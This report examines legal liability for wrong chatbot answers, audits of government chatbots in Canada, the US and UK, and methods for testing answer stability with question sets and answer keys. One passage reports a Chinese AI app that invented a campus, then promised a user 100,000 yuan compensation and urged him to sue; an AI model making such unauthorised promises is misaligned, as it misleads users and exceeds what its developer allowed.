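DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site. DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling as of June 2026. However, California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

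*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, says a company is responsible for what its AI agent does as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The regulator tells companies to test agents before using them, check them regularly and fix problems quickly. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In one of the regulator's examples, an agent does "not always" take a shop's extended returns policy into account when it handles refunds, which could well mean that it treats the same request differently from one run to the next.

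Chinese courts have been more lenient, at least towards general-purpose assistants. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about a university and got details of a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the app promised him compensation if it was wrong (100,000 yuan, according to Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG) and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost, in December 2025 according to Song and Wang or January 2026 according to Liang. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Song and Wang say the court also counted in the developer's favour that the company had used common measures to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors.

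This does not directly contradict *Moffatt*. Air Canada was describing its own refund policy, which it could set and easily check, while the app's developer had no special knowledge of a university's campuses. The Chinese approach also depends on fault. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court made ordinary fault the general rule for harm caused by AI, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Courts there are to consider what the company did to prevent harm and whether it could foresee and control the risk.

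Where liability depends on fault, a company that asked its chatbot each common refund question fifty times and corrected the unstable answers has some evidence that it took care. If it found the same instability and launched the chatbot anyway, the test records would help a customer show that the company was at fault.

### When a public body gives the wrong answer

People misinformed by the state usually have a weaker claim. Under a doctrine called estoppel, a court can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on, but US courts rarely apply it to the federal government. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a former Navy welder on a disability pension had asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him a rule that Congress had already changed. The welder worked extra hours, lost six months of his pension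 and sued the agency. The Supreme Court ruled against him because money can leave the Treasury only if a statute allows it, and an employee's mistake cannot change the statute. The Court left open whether estoppel could apply to the government in other kinds of cases.

In an earlier decision, Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), the Court found that a healthcare provider had been unreasonable to rely on oral advice about Medicare payments. One reason was that written advice makes its author reflect and lets other people review it. A chatbot's reply is in writing, but no official has reflected on it, and nobody can review it unless somebody keeps a copy.

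The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined this problem in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), before generative chatbots were common. A main example was the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US tax authority that asks taxpayers a series of questions and then gives an answer. They argue that such tools make complicated law look simpler and more certain than it is, and that people who follow a wrong answer get little legal protection. Wealthier taxpayers can pay for a professional opinion, which may protect them from penalties if the opinion is wrong.

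The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on their research for its non-binding Recommendation 2022-3. It urged agencies to let users obtain, where practicable, a written record of their exchange with an automated tool, including the date and time. It also asked agencies to consider whether relying on a tool in good faith should be a defence against penalties, and to publicise what they decide. Such a defence would be easier to reconcile with *Richmond* than a right to payment, because cancelling a penalty does not grant a benefit that Congress has not authorised.

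Under the UK doctrine of legitimate expectation, people can sometimes hold a public body to what it told them. In *ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority tried to close a home after promising a small group of severely disabled people that they could stay there for as long as they chose. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. But the statement generally has to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a test from a 1989 tax case, and a person who asks for individual advice must have disclosed all the relevant facts. Published guidance can also meet this standard, but in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers who relied on an official booklet about tax residence lost in the Supreme Court because the booklet as a whole did not support their reading.

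A chatbot's reply may fail this test for several reasons. It often comes with a warning to check the answer, which a court could treat as a qualification. The person asking may have left out a relevant fact. Even a clear reply will not normally let a public body do something that legislation forbids, such as accept an appeal after an absolute statutory deadline. Someone who loses money by relying on a wrong answer may do better to complain to an ombudsman, who can recommend compensation for bad administration without having to find that the answer was binding.

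### Proving what the chatbot said

Unstable answers make all these claims harder to prove, and even repeating the question many times may not show what the chatbot originally said. Suppose Moffatt had taken no screenshot and had used a generative chatbot that gave the wrong rule in one run out of twenty. If the airline then asked the question twenty times, it would have about a 36% chance of getting the correct rule every time. If the chatbot was wrong only once in a hundred runs, that chance would be about 82%. Twenty correct replies would therefore not disprove Moffatt's account.

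If one of the airline's twenty runs had produced a wrong answer, Moffatt's account would have been more plausible, but the runs still wouldn't have shown which answer Moffatt received. With a scripted chatbot, the airline could look up the script in use the day Moffatt used it.

Instability can also weaken the argument that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had no reason to doubt the reply. A customer who asked twice, got different answers and acted on the more generous one would find it harder to argue that they had no reason for doubt. In a British claim against a public body, two contradictory replies would hardly count as a clear and unambiguous statement.

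Different records settle different parts of such a dispute:

| What has to be proved | Record that would help | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot told this person | The whole conversation, with links, date, time and a reference number | Both sides |
| That the answer was wrong that day | Dated copies of the rule and the official web page | Both sides |
| That the person acted on it | A booking, payment or letter dated after the reply | The person |
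| What produced the answer | The model version, instructions and retrieved passages | The operator |
| Whether the operator took care | Test results, earlier complaints and dated corrections | The operator |

A cropped screenshot may leave out a warning, a fact or an earlier message that affected the answer, and it is easy to alter. The best proof is a transcript that the user can download and the operator can match to its log by reference number. Liang advises AI providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings and terms of service, which would help show what a user saw at the time.

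Operators also need to keep these records long enough. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after the chat, and the tribunal ruled fifteen months after the chat. If the airline had deleted its log after 30 days, the period New York set for MyCity, the log would have been gone before the screenshot arrived. A log kept for a year would have been gone before the ruling, unless the airline had saved the conversation when it received the complaint. Public posts are not a reliable substitute, since the Reddit post where eWeek found the Cursor bot's email had already been deleted.

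An operator that cannot produce its records may lose a case because of it. Air Canada disputed the size of Moffatt's claim but gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. He accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight, which Moffatt said an employee had given over the phone. A tribunal could reason the same way about a missing chat log, though an operator would have a better excuse if it had deleted the log on a published schedule before anyone complained.

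## What official and independent tests have measured

Tribunals and reporters usually have only a few chatbot replies to examine, while auditors, tax specialists and the chatbots' own operators have asked longer lists of questions and counted the correct answers. Their results are better evidence of accuracy than any press report, but none of these testers reported how often a chatbot gave the same answer twice. A reader interested in stability has to infer from each test's design which differences between answers it could have revealed.

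### Six questions for a Canadian tax chatbot

Canada's tax authority, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), announced a chatbot named Charlie in 2020. Charlie took its answers from scripts, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that people had asked it more than 18 million questions by late 2025.

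In *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, published in October 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested Charlie with six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two accurately, while other public AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five accurately. The auditors judged the answers themselves and do not mention repeating any question.

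A sample of six leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result. It runs from about 10% to 70% for Charlie's two in six and from about 44% to 97% for the other tools' five in six, so the ranges overlap considerably. Asking Charlie and the other tools the same six questions makes the comparison only slightly more precise. Even if the other tools got everything right that Charlie did, only three questions separated them. If the tools were equally accurate, all three would favor the same side by chance one time in four, as with three tosses of a fair coin.

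The gap may still be real. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs that Charlie had trouble with business taxes because it contained only general information on personal income tax, according to the record on openparliament.ca. A scripted chatbot with no script for a subject will fail every question on it, every time people ask.

Charlie was scripted, so asking each question once was probably enough. The other tools were probably generative, in which case each question needed to be asked more than once. A tool that answers each question correctly two times in three would still score at least five out of six in about 35% of tests.

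### The same audit by telephone

The auditors also tested the agency's human staff. Between February and May 2025, they made 167 calls with general tax questions and judged each answer for accuracy and completeness. They then listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 in each area, some of which included general questions.

| Area | Auditors' own calls: accurate | Auditors' own calls: complete | General questions in recorded calls: accurate |
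|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% |

Press coverage compared Charlie's one-in-three score with the agents' 17%, but the two figures cover different subjects. If the three areas count equally, as they did in Charlie's test, the agents averaged 42% on the auditors' calls. That is well within Charlie's range of 10% to 70%, so the audit cannot show whether people got better answers from the agents or from Charlie.

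The telephone test may have come closer to measuring stability than the chatbot test did. The auditors write that during the calls they "asked a maximum of 5 questions". If that was the limit for the whole exercise, each question went to more than 30 agents on average, and the auditors had the data to measure how often two agents gave different answers. If it was the limit for each call, few questions may have been repeated. The published percentages don't show whether agents gave different answers to the same question. An accuracy of 56% on benefits could mean that they did, or that they all got an easy question right and a hard one wrong. Separate results for each question would have shown which.

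The Canada Revenue Agency had been reporting that its agents were 94% accurate. Its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, described 167 calls as a small sample and pointed to the agency's own reviews of more than 130,000. But about 80% of the calls the agency receives concern a taxpayer's own file, on which agents do better. The auditors also found one call that an agency reviewer had marked accurate after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

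The measured accuracy of one group of people ranged from 17% to 94%, depending on the questions and the judge. The figures from recorded calls are also uncertain, because only about a fifth of all calls are general, so each of those three percentages may come from around ten calls. Comparing a chatbot's scores from March and June requires the same questions and the same marking, since a change in either could look like a change in the chatbot.

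### Charlie's generative successor

The CRA was running a generative version of its chatbot by April 2025, and planned to expand its source material that November from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. According to Nardi, the agency told Parliament that the generative version scored "approximately 90%" in testing before release. The agency had earlier said that the "accuracy threshold" for the older chatbot, Charlie, was 70% for a period. Nardi's article does not say how many questions the 90% was based on, and the agency does not appear to have said whether it asked any of them more than once.

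The agency added that nobody could determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample would give a close estimate. If experts marked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that people asked the chatbot more than 657,000 questions in the 2026 tax season, far more than such a sample would need, but it gives no accuracy figure.

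There has been at least one small outside test. Tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine conversations with the generative chatbot and found one plainly wrong response, according to an online summary of the press article *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*. Eight out of nine is consistent with the agency's 90% figure, but with so few conversations, it is also consistent with a true rate below 60%.

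### Following the menus of a US tax chatbot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a scripted chatbot since December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration tested it in March 2025 and published the findings in June 2026 in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*.

The inspectors tested the chatbot's menus and its search box separately. They followed 206 routes through the menus, each from the opening prompt to the closing survey, and found 29 replies that needed improvement. Some had broken links, and one offered a tax form for download without instructions for filling it in. The inspectors reported the 29 replies as 14% of the 206 routes, but a route can contain several replies, so this is not exactly the percentage of replies that needed improvement.

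The search box did far worse. The inspectors typed in 53 terms, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave too little information. "Debit Card" brought back only the opening menu, and other terms brought up computer code.

The inspectors checked whether replies were sufficient, a looser standard than legal correctness, and they do not mention repeating any route or term. Testing each route once is reasonable for a scripted chatbot, which has a limited number of routes, and a tester can follow hundreds of them without worrying much about chance. Repeating the same routes after an update would show which replies had changed. The IRS has since reported correcting the broken links and weak replies, so a second test would now be useful.

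The inspectors did not try several phrasings of the same question in the search box, so they learned that many terms fail but not how often a different phrasing would have succeeded. They also found that the Spanish version had no search box, which left its users with only the menus.

The IRS could not have filled these gaps from its own records, because it had no performance measures for the chatbot. The chatbot asked users at the end of a session whether the information had been helpful, and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told the inspectors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Statistics from the related live-chat service showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. Testers who plan to rely on an operator's logs should first check a few entries against the original conversations.

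### GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90%

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many failures are therefore answers that are correct but incomplete.

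In the web pilot, GDS staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, and in the later app pilot they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. GDS does not state which sample produced the 90% figure, or whether the 76% figure came from the same questions.

Even if both figures came from the same 100 questions, the 14-point rise wouldn't show how many answers changed. At least 14 must have gone from wrong to right, but all 24 wrong answers could have become right while 10 right ones became wrong, making 34 changes. A citizen who asked one of those ten questions both times would have received a right answer first and a wrong one later.

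The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses six criteria to evaluate the chatbot. One is reliability, which it defines as "consistent performance and answers". The others are groundedness in GOV.UK text, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, and reputational safety. GDS has published figures for accuracy, the share of in-scope questions answered (88%), average response time (10.7 seconds) and jailbreak attempts blocked (all 508), but its two accounts of the testing give no figure for consistency.

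GDS could probably measure run-to-run variation without much difficulty. Its automated evaluation already tests the chatbot on questions with known answers whenever the developers make a change, and the same system could run those questions several times with no change in between. GDS may well do this internally, since it is difficult to see how else it would assess its fifth criterion, but no results are public.

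### An outside check by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 with common tax questions. Three of them appear in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026):

- **Whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to file a tax return.** The chatbot correctly gave £10,000 of savings income as the threshold, and added that other factors could still require a return.
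- **Whether capital gains tax is due on a house given to a sister.** The chatbot said no tax would arise. In fact the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due.
- **Whether someone with a £33,000 pension has to repay a winter heating payment.** The chatbot began with a confident no. But the rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, and the question mentions only a pension.

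LITRG judged the chatbot less than 90% accurate on tax, but noted that its own sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only one subject. It doesn't publish a score or the number of questions, and it doesn't mention asking any question twice, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot gets the gift question wrong every time or only sometimes.

The heating question is the most useful of the three for designing a test. The chatbot's reply opened with a flat "no", when the right answer is "it depends on your other income". Later in the reply, it told the user to check whether their income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. A strict marker would fail the reply for its first line, while a lenient marker would pass it because the condition appears later. If the strict marker scored one run and the lenient marker the next, the chatbot would look unstable even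 if both replies were identical.

### Three trials of Canada's AI Answers

Canada's government has a second chatbot, AI Answers, which covers the whole federal government. The Canada.ca Experience Office ran three public trials of it between June 2025 and January 2026 and had experts mark a sample of the answers.

| Trial | Questions asked | Answers judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800, or 13% (the two conflict) | 94% |
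| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 (35%) | 95% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 (36%), of which 174 by software | 96.7% |

The Office gives two incompatible figures for how many answers experts evaluated in the first trial. It reports 800 answers, which would be 45% of the questions, but also gives the share as 13%, which would be about 230 answers. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the Office's statement that experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions overall. With 800, that share would be closer to 38%. The margin of error around the 94% is about three points either way with 230 answers and less than two with 800.

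The rise from 94% to 96.7% is hard to interpret. Each trial used whatever questions visitors typed, and the Office placed its invitations on different pages each time, so the third trial drew far more people from pages on employment insurance and public-service pensions. In that trial the departments also marked at least a quarter of the questions about their own content, which may have made the sample less random. The chatbot also changed, even during a trial. When the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, staff added special instructions for budget questions within the hour, so the second trial's 95% is an average over at least two versions of the chatbot.

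The Office graded 95% of answers in its second trial as accurate, but only 80.5% as "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. The "golden" standard sounds closer to the one GDS applies, so the Canadian chatbot's 95% and the British chatbot's 90% don't show that the Canadian one is better.

The trials included no planned repeats of questions to test stability. Many visitors must have asked much the same thing among the nearly 8,000 questions, and the Office could have compared the answers they got. It did something related in the third trial, using software to score 174 answers that resembled earlier answers to similar questions. But if the software scored only answers that resembled earlier ones, it would have skipped any that contradicted them, which are the answers a stability test is meant to find.

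In the third trial, accuracy was nearly equal in English (96.9%) and French (96.1%), a result the Office is proud of. Similar averages don't mean that a question gets the same answer in both languages. Priest's equal averages between groups of writers also hid disagreements about individual complaints. Testing this would require asking the same questions in both languages and comparing each pair of answers.

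In the trials, answers to follow-up questions in the same session were 2% more likely to contain errors, which supports starting a fresh conversation for each run. The Office was still investigating the cause.

### Scoring 11 models fact by fact

The largest of these tests, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, examines general language models rather than an official chatbot. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote its 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice. The researchers then tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

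To score a reply, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into individual claims and marks those that the expected answer supports. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum).

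Suppose the expected answer contains five facts and a model's reply contains eight claims, four of them supported. Precision is 4/8, or 0.5, and recall is 4/5, or 0.8. The score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.

When the models got only basic instructions, their average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. No model refused more than 1.4% of questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The models' replies also contained an average of 5 to 17 claims beyond those in the expected answers.

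Those extra claims raise a doubt about the judge. Suppose an expected answer has 10 facts and the reply makes 27 claims, about the average excess for Claude 4.5 Haiku. If each fact could support only one claim, precision would be at most 10/27, and the score could not exceed 0.54. Haiku's average score was 0.87, so the judge must often have counted one fact as support for several claims or accepted claims that were not in the expected answer. The researchers checked 100 outputs from various stages by hand and found that the judge agreed well with people, so repetition in the replies may explain most of the high score.

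A bigger problem here is that the score gives every fact the same weight. If the expected answer has ten facts, a reply that makes ten claims and gets nine right scores 0.9, which is higher than the average of any model tested. But if the wrong claim is the deadline for an appeal, a person who relies on the reply may lose the right to appeal. Two runs could also score 0.9 each and give different deadlines.

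### What "high variance" means in the benchmark

The test did not measure whether the models change their answers, though a reader could easily think so from the way the findings are worded. The researchers list "high variance undermines utility" among their main findings, and the Open Data Institute, which led the work, summarises it by calling AI models "inconsistent and hard to rely upon".

The variance refers to how much each model's scores differed from question to question. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 across the models, so a model did very well on some questions and badly on others. The researchers asked each model each question only once under each set of instructions, so they had no second run to compare with the first.

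The two imaginary chatbots both score 90%, but one has fixed faults and the other has random faults. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single pass gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 for both, although only the random-fault chatbot ever switches between right and wrong on the same question.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0 so that others could reproduce their results. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word, and at 0 the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes most of the variation that a stability test would measure, and people using ordinary chat apps usually can't choose this setting.

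The researchers also ran every model on the benchmark a second time, with three sample answers added to its instructions. Six of the eleven averages fell and five rose. Operators often rewrite instructions, and comparing the two runs question by question would show how many answers such an edit can change, but the published tables give only averages and spreads.

### Which differences each test could detect

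Most of these tests could detect differences between two channels, the chatbot and the official text, well. A judge marks an answer as accurate by comparing it with the official text, so every failure is a disagreement between the two. The test is only as reliable as that text, and the AI Answers trials found outdated instructions on the government's own pages.

| Test | Questions | Repeats of a question | Judge | Differences the design could detect |
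|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie and other public tools | 6 | None reported | Auditors | Between Charlie, the other tools and the correct rule |
| Canadian tax agents by phone | At most 5, in total or per call | Likely, but no results by question | Auditors | Possibly between one agent and another |
| IRS chatbot | 206 menu routes, 53 search terms | None reported | Inspectors | Between the English and Spanish versions; over time, if repeated |
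| GOV.UK Chat, by its operator | 1,084 and 1,338 answers reviewed in two pilots | None published | Experts and software | Between chatbot and official guidance |
| GOV.UK Chat, by tax specialists | Not published | None reported | Tax specialists | Between chatbot and tax rules |
| AI Answers | 7,851 from the public, about 30% judged | Only by coincidence | Experts and some software | Between chatbot and official guidance |
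| CitizenQuery-UK | 7,355, or 500 for the ChatGPT models | One run under each of two sets of instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | Between model and official text; between sets of instructions |

None of the chatbot tests could detect variation between runs, and none compared several wordings of one question while keeping every fact the same. Several tests cover two or more dates, but the operators either used different questions each time or did not say that they had reused them, so readers cannot attribute a change in the score to a change in the answers.

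An accuracy figure does set an upper limit on instability, however. Suppose every question has one right operative answer and a chatbot gives it 95% of the time. The chance that two runs are both right is lowest when errors are spread evenly across all questions, which makes it 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. So at most about 10% of questions can be expected to get two different answers. The limit is 19% at 90% accuracy and about 6.5% at 96.7%. The actual rate can be lower, and at any of these scores it would be zero if the chatbot always got the same questions wrong in the same way.

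Refusals can greatly raise the maximum share of questions that could get different outcomes when asked twice. If GDS calculated its 90% only from the questions GOV.UK Chat answered, then an in-scope question gets an accurate answer 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79%, of the time. The chance that two runs both succeed could then be as low as 63%, so up to 37% of questions could get two different outcomes. These could include an answer one time and a refusal the next, which the New York auditors saw with their question about restaurant trash. A published accuracy score is therefore much more informative about stability when the operator also states how it counted refusals.

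Testers have a good reason to ask each question only once: for a fixed number of runs, 1,000 different questions give a better estimate of average accuracy than 100 questions asked ten times each. But repeating questions to a chatbot takes little time. The Canadian auditors' 150 calls to the general phone lines took an average of 50 minutes each, or 125 hours in all. Asking a chatbot their six questions 20 times each would take 120 runs. At GOV.UK Chat's average speed, the replies would arrive in a little over 20 minutes, not counting the time needed to mark them.

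## Choosing the questions and writing the answer key

Most of the work in a stability test is choosing the questions and deciding, before the first run, what counts as a right answer to each. Asking a chatbot the same question twenty times takes only a few minutes.

### Where the questions come from

The best questions are ones people have already asked. An operator can draw a random sample from its chatbot's log, and should add helpline enquiries and complaints, because the log leaves out anyone who gave up and phoned. An outside tester can ask advice charities what their clients want to know. The tester deletes names and reference numbers but keeps the wording, including spelling mistakes.

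For *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) wrote questions about US benefits from scratch because real searches may contain private or immigration-related details. In *Towards Custom AI Benchmarking for the Government of Canada*, Bernier-Colborne, Gauthier and Vajjala (2026) generated bilingual questions automatically from public government documents, much as the CitizenQuery researchers did with GOV.UK pages.

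Questions are easy to generate with a model, but a model working from an official page tends to reuse the page's wording and include every relevant fact listed there, whereas real people leave facts out. *CIVI* (2026), a framework for testing AI search on civic information, instructs the question-writing model to write as a real person would and to avoid trivia. *HoosierHelp* (2026), which tests AI agents that help people find social services, simulates users who ramble or lose patience. Neither technique ensures that some questions omit the fact that decides the answer, so a person still has to check that some do. Most of the test questions should be real enquiries, with invented ones for rules too new or too rare to appear in a log.

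The tester then weights each subject by how many people ask about it and how much a wrong answer would harm them. Suppose an advice chatbot's log covers three subjects, and the tester scores harm from 1 (a wasted trip) to 10 (a lost home).

| Subject | Askers a month | Harm | Weight | Share of 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office opening hours | 500 | 1 | 500 | 25 |
| Repaying a heating payment | 100 | 3 | 300 | 15 |
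| Deadline to contest an eviction | 40 | 10 | 400 | 20 |

If the tester allotted questions by use alone, evictions would get about four. The harm scores are judgements, so the tester should publish them. When questions are allotted by both use and harm, the tester should report a plain average, because weighting the results again would count both factors twice. If there is no log of what people ask, the tester can use the number of people a rule affects as a rough substitute for the number who ask about it.

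### Settled rules, missing facts and discretion

Some questions include every fact needed to apply the rule. In an example from *PAYE14020*, a page in a manual by the UK tax authority, HMRC, a pensioner with a total income of £36,000 must repay all of a £200 winter fuel payment. A chatbot that says "part of it" is wrong, because the charge is not phased in as income rises.

Other questions leave out the fact that decides the answer. A correct reply either explains how the answer depends on that fact or asks the user for it. If the chatbot asks, the tester sends the same scripted response in every run and marks the final answer as well. *RADAR* (2026), which includes questions on twenty public services, also uses scripted follow-ups, such as "How long does it take?"

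Where an official has discretion, or the law is unsettled, nobody can know the outcome in advance. If someone asks whether the council will cancel their fine because they were in hospital, a correct reply explains who decides, what that person considers and how to apply. A flat yes is wrong even if the council later cancels the fine. Two runs agree if they give the same decision-maker, considerations and procedure.

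The test also needs some questions that the chatbot should decline. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a separate set of such questions, which the researchers cut to 61 for a chatbot they had to prompt by hand. Keeping these questions separate prevents a proper refusal from counting as a failure to answer.

### One entry in full

Operators may already have part of an answer key. The documentation for GOV.UK Chat's testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, describes datasets that pair a user's input with an expected output. A key for rules also needs the conditions a reply must state, the legal source, the date from which the answer applies and the date of the next review.

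LITRG's question to GOV.UK Chat about a £33,000 pension and a heating payment is a good example. The government pays winter fuel payments to pensioners, then recovers them through the tax system from most people whose income is over £35,000. According to the official page, *If your income is over £35,000*, the test is total income before deductions, and a partner's income does not count. Someone with £35,000 keeps the whole payment but would lose all of it with £1 more income, according to the magazine Tax Adviser.

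The £33,000 pension in the question is £2,000 below the limit, so £2,001 of taxable interest would change the answer. Interest from an ISA, a tax-free savings account, would make no difference. The state pension might also change the answer. If the £33,000 is a workplace pension and the person also gets a £12,000 state pension, the amount in an example from LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge* (2026), their income is £45,000.

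The charge comes from section 57 and Schedule 10 of the *Finance Act 2026*. A government policy paper, *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025), gives the start date and the definition of total income. A minister confirmed on 5 November that the threshold was still £35,000 (UK Parliament, *Winter Fuel Payment*, 2026).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question (adapted from LITRG's) | My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give you back my heating payment? |
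| Class | Missing fact: total taxable income for the tax year |
| Operative answer | It depends on your total taxable income. At £35,000 or less, you keep the payment. Above that, you repay all of it. |
| Conditions the reply must state | All taxable income counts, not only the pension; the limit is £35,000 |
| Conditions it may omit | A partner's income does not count; people on certain benefits, such as pension credit, are exempt |
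| Also correct | Asking for the person's total taxable income |
| Scripted follow-up | "My only other income is £2,400 of taxable savings interest." Final answer: yes, repay all of it. |
| Legal source | Finance Act 2026, section 57 and Schedule 10; Income Tax Act 2007, section 23 |
| Holds from | 6 April 2025, for payments made from winter 2025 |
| Last checked | 5 November 2026 |
| Next review | 6 April 2027, or the next Budget if that is sooner |

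The benefits exemption is optional here because someone with a £33,000 pension is very unlikely to receive pension credit. A key should require only the conditions that could realistically change the answer for the person asking. Otherwise, short, useful replies will fail for leaving out law that does not concern them.

### When the first line says "no"

GOV.UK Chat's reply to LITRG opened with "no" and mentioned the income threshold only later. LITRG saw a real risk that people would stop reading after the first line.

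The tester needs a rule for such replies before the test starts. One workable rule is to treat the first sentence that answers the question as the chatbot's answer, and to count a condition as part of that answer only if it appears in the same sentence or the next one.

| Reply | Operative answer | Condition | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on your total income", followed by the limit | Depends | Immediate | Correct |
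| "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" | Depends | Immediate | Correct |
| A question about the person's total income | Asks for the fact | Not yet due | Correct so far |
| "No", with advice to check total income several lines later | No | Late | Wrong |
| "No", with no condition | No | Missing | Wrong |

GOV.UK Chat's reply is therefore coded "no, condition late" and marked wrong. This is harsh, because a careful reader would have got the right answer from it. But the condition has its own column, so anyone who prefers a lenient standard can re-mark the results without rerunning the test. The choice of standard also affects stability. If six of ten replies are "it depends" and four are "no" with a late condition, stability is 60% under the strict standard and 100% under a lenient one that treats both as "it depends".

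### Rewording the question without changing the facts

To find out whether wording affects the answer, the tester writes several variants of each question that share one key entry.

| Variant | Wording |
|---|---|
| Official terms | My pension is £33,000. Will I have to pay the Winter Fuel Payment charge? |
| Plain wording | I get £33,000 pension. Will you want my heating money back? |
| Misspelling | my pention is £33,000 do i have to give you back my heeting payment |
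| Welsh | Mae fy mhensiwn yn £33,000. Oes rhaid i mi roi fy nhaliad gwresogi yn ôl i chi? |
| Premise leading to "no" | My pension is £33,000, so I can keep my heating payment, can't I? |
| Premise leading to "yes" | My pension is £33,000, so I have to give back my heating payment, don't I? |

The wording "My income is £33,000. Do I have to give you back my heating payment?" changes the right answer, though it looks just as harmless. If £33,000 is the person's whole income, they keep the payment, and a chatbot that answers "no" is correct.

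To catch such slips, the tester lists the deciding words before anyone rewrites the question. Here they are "pension", the figure, and the words showing that the person has received the payment. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of AI and tax law, gives its rewriting model a list of text it must not change, including defined legal terms. A plain-language version has to replace official terms, so that rule is too strict here, but figures, dates and negatives can stay exactly as they are. Software can check that these are unchanged, but it cannot check that the meaning is, a limit that *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) acknowledges in its own word-by-word check.

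Two people who know the rule should read each variant of a question without seeing the original and write down the operative answer. If either answer differs from the key, the tester drops the variant. If the variant is a translation, a second translator can first put it back into English. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, and never selected rewrites based on how the tested models answered. A tester who keeps only the variants that change the chatbot's answer will make it look less stable than it is.

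### How much rewording changes

Rewording a question can make a chatbot's search miss the right rule before the model writes anything. Sapru phrased 25 benefit questions in both official and everyday language and searched 51 passages for the right rule. A standard word-matching search put a correct passage in its top five for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones (44%). People type "food stamps" where the rule uses "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program". Adding a list of such equivalents raised the 44% to 80%. Sapru treats this gain as an upper limit because the same process produced the list and the questions.

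GOV.UK Chat searches with embeddings, which Sapru did not test. Embeddings should handle synonyms better, but they may not solve the problem entirely. In *Small Learned Projections*, a system built on embeddings found the right text in its top ten for 98% of 194 legal cases when the researchers reworded the queries and stored texts together. The figure fell to 79% when they reworded only the queries, even though the changes were mild.

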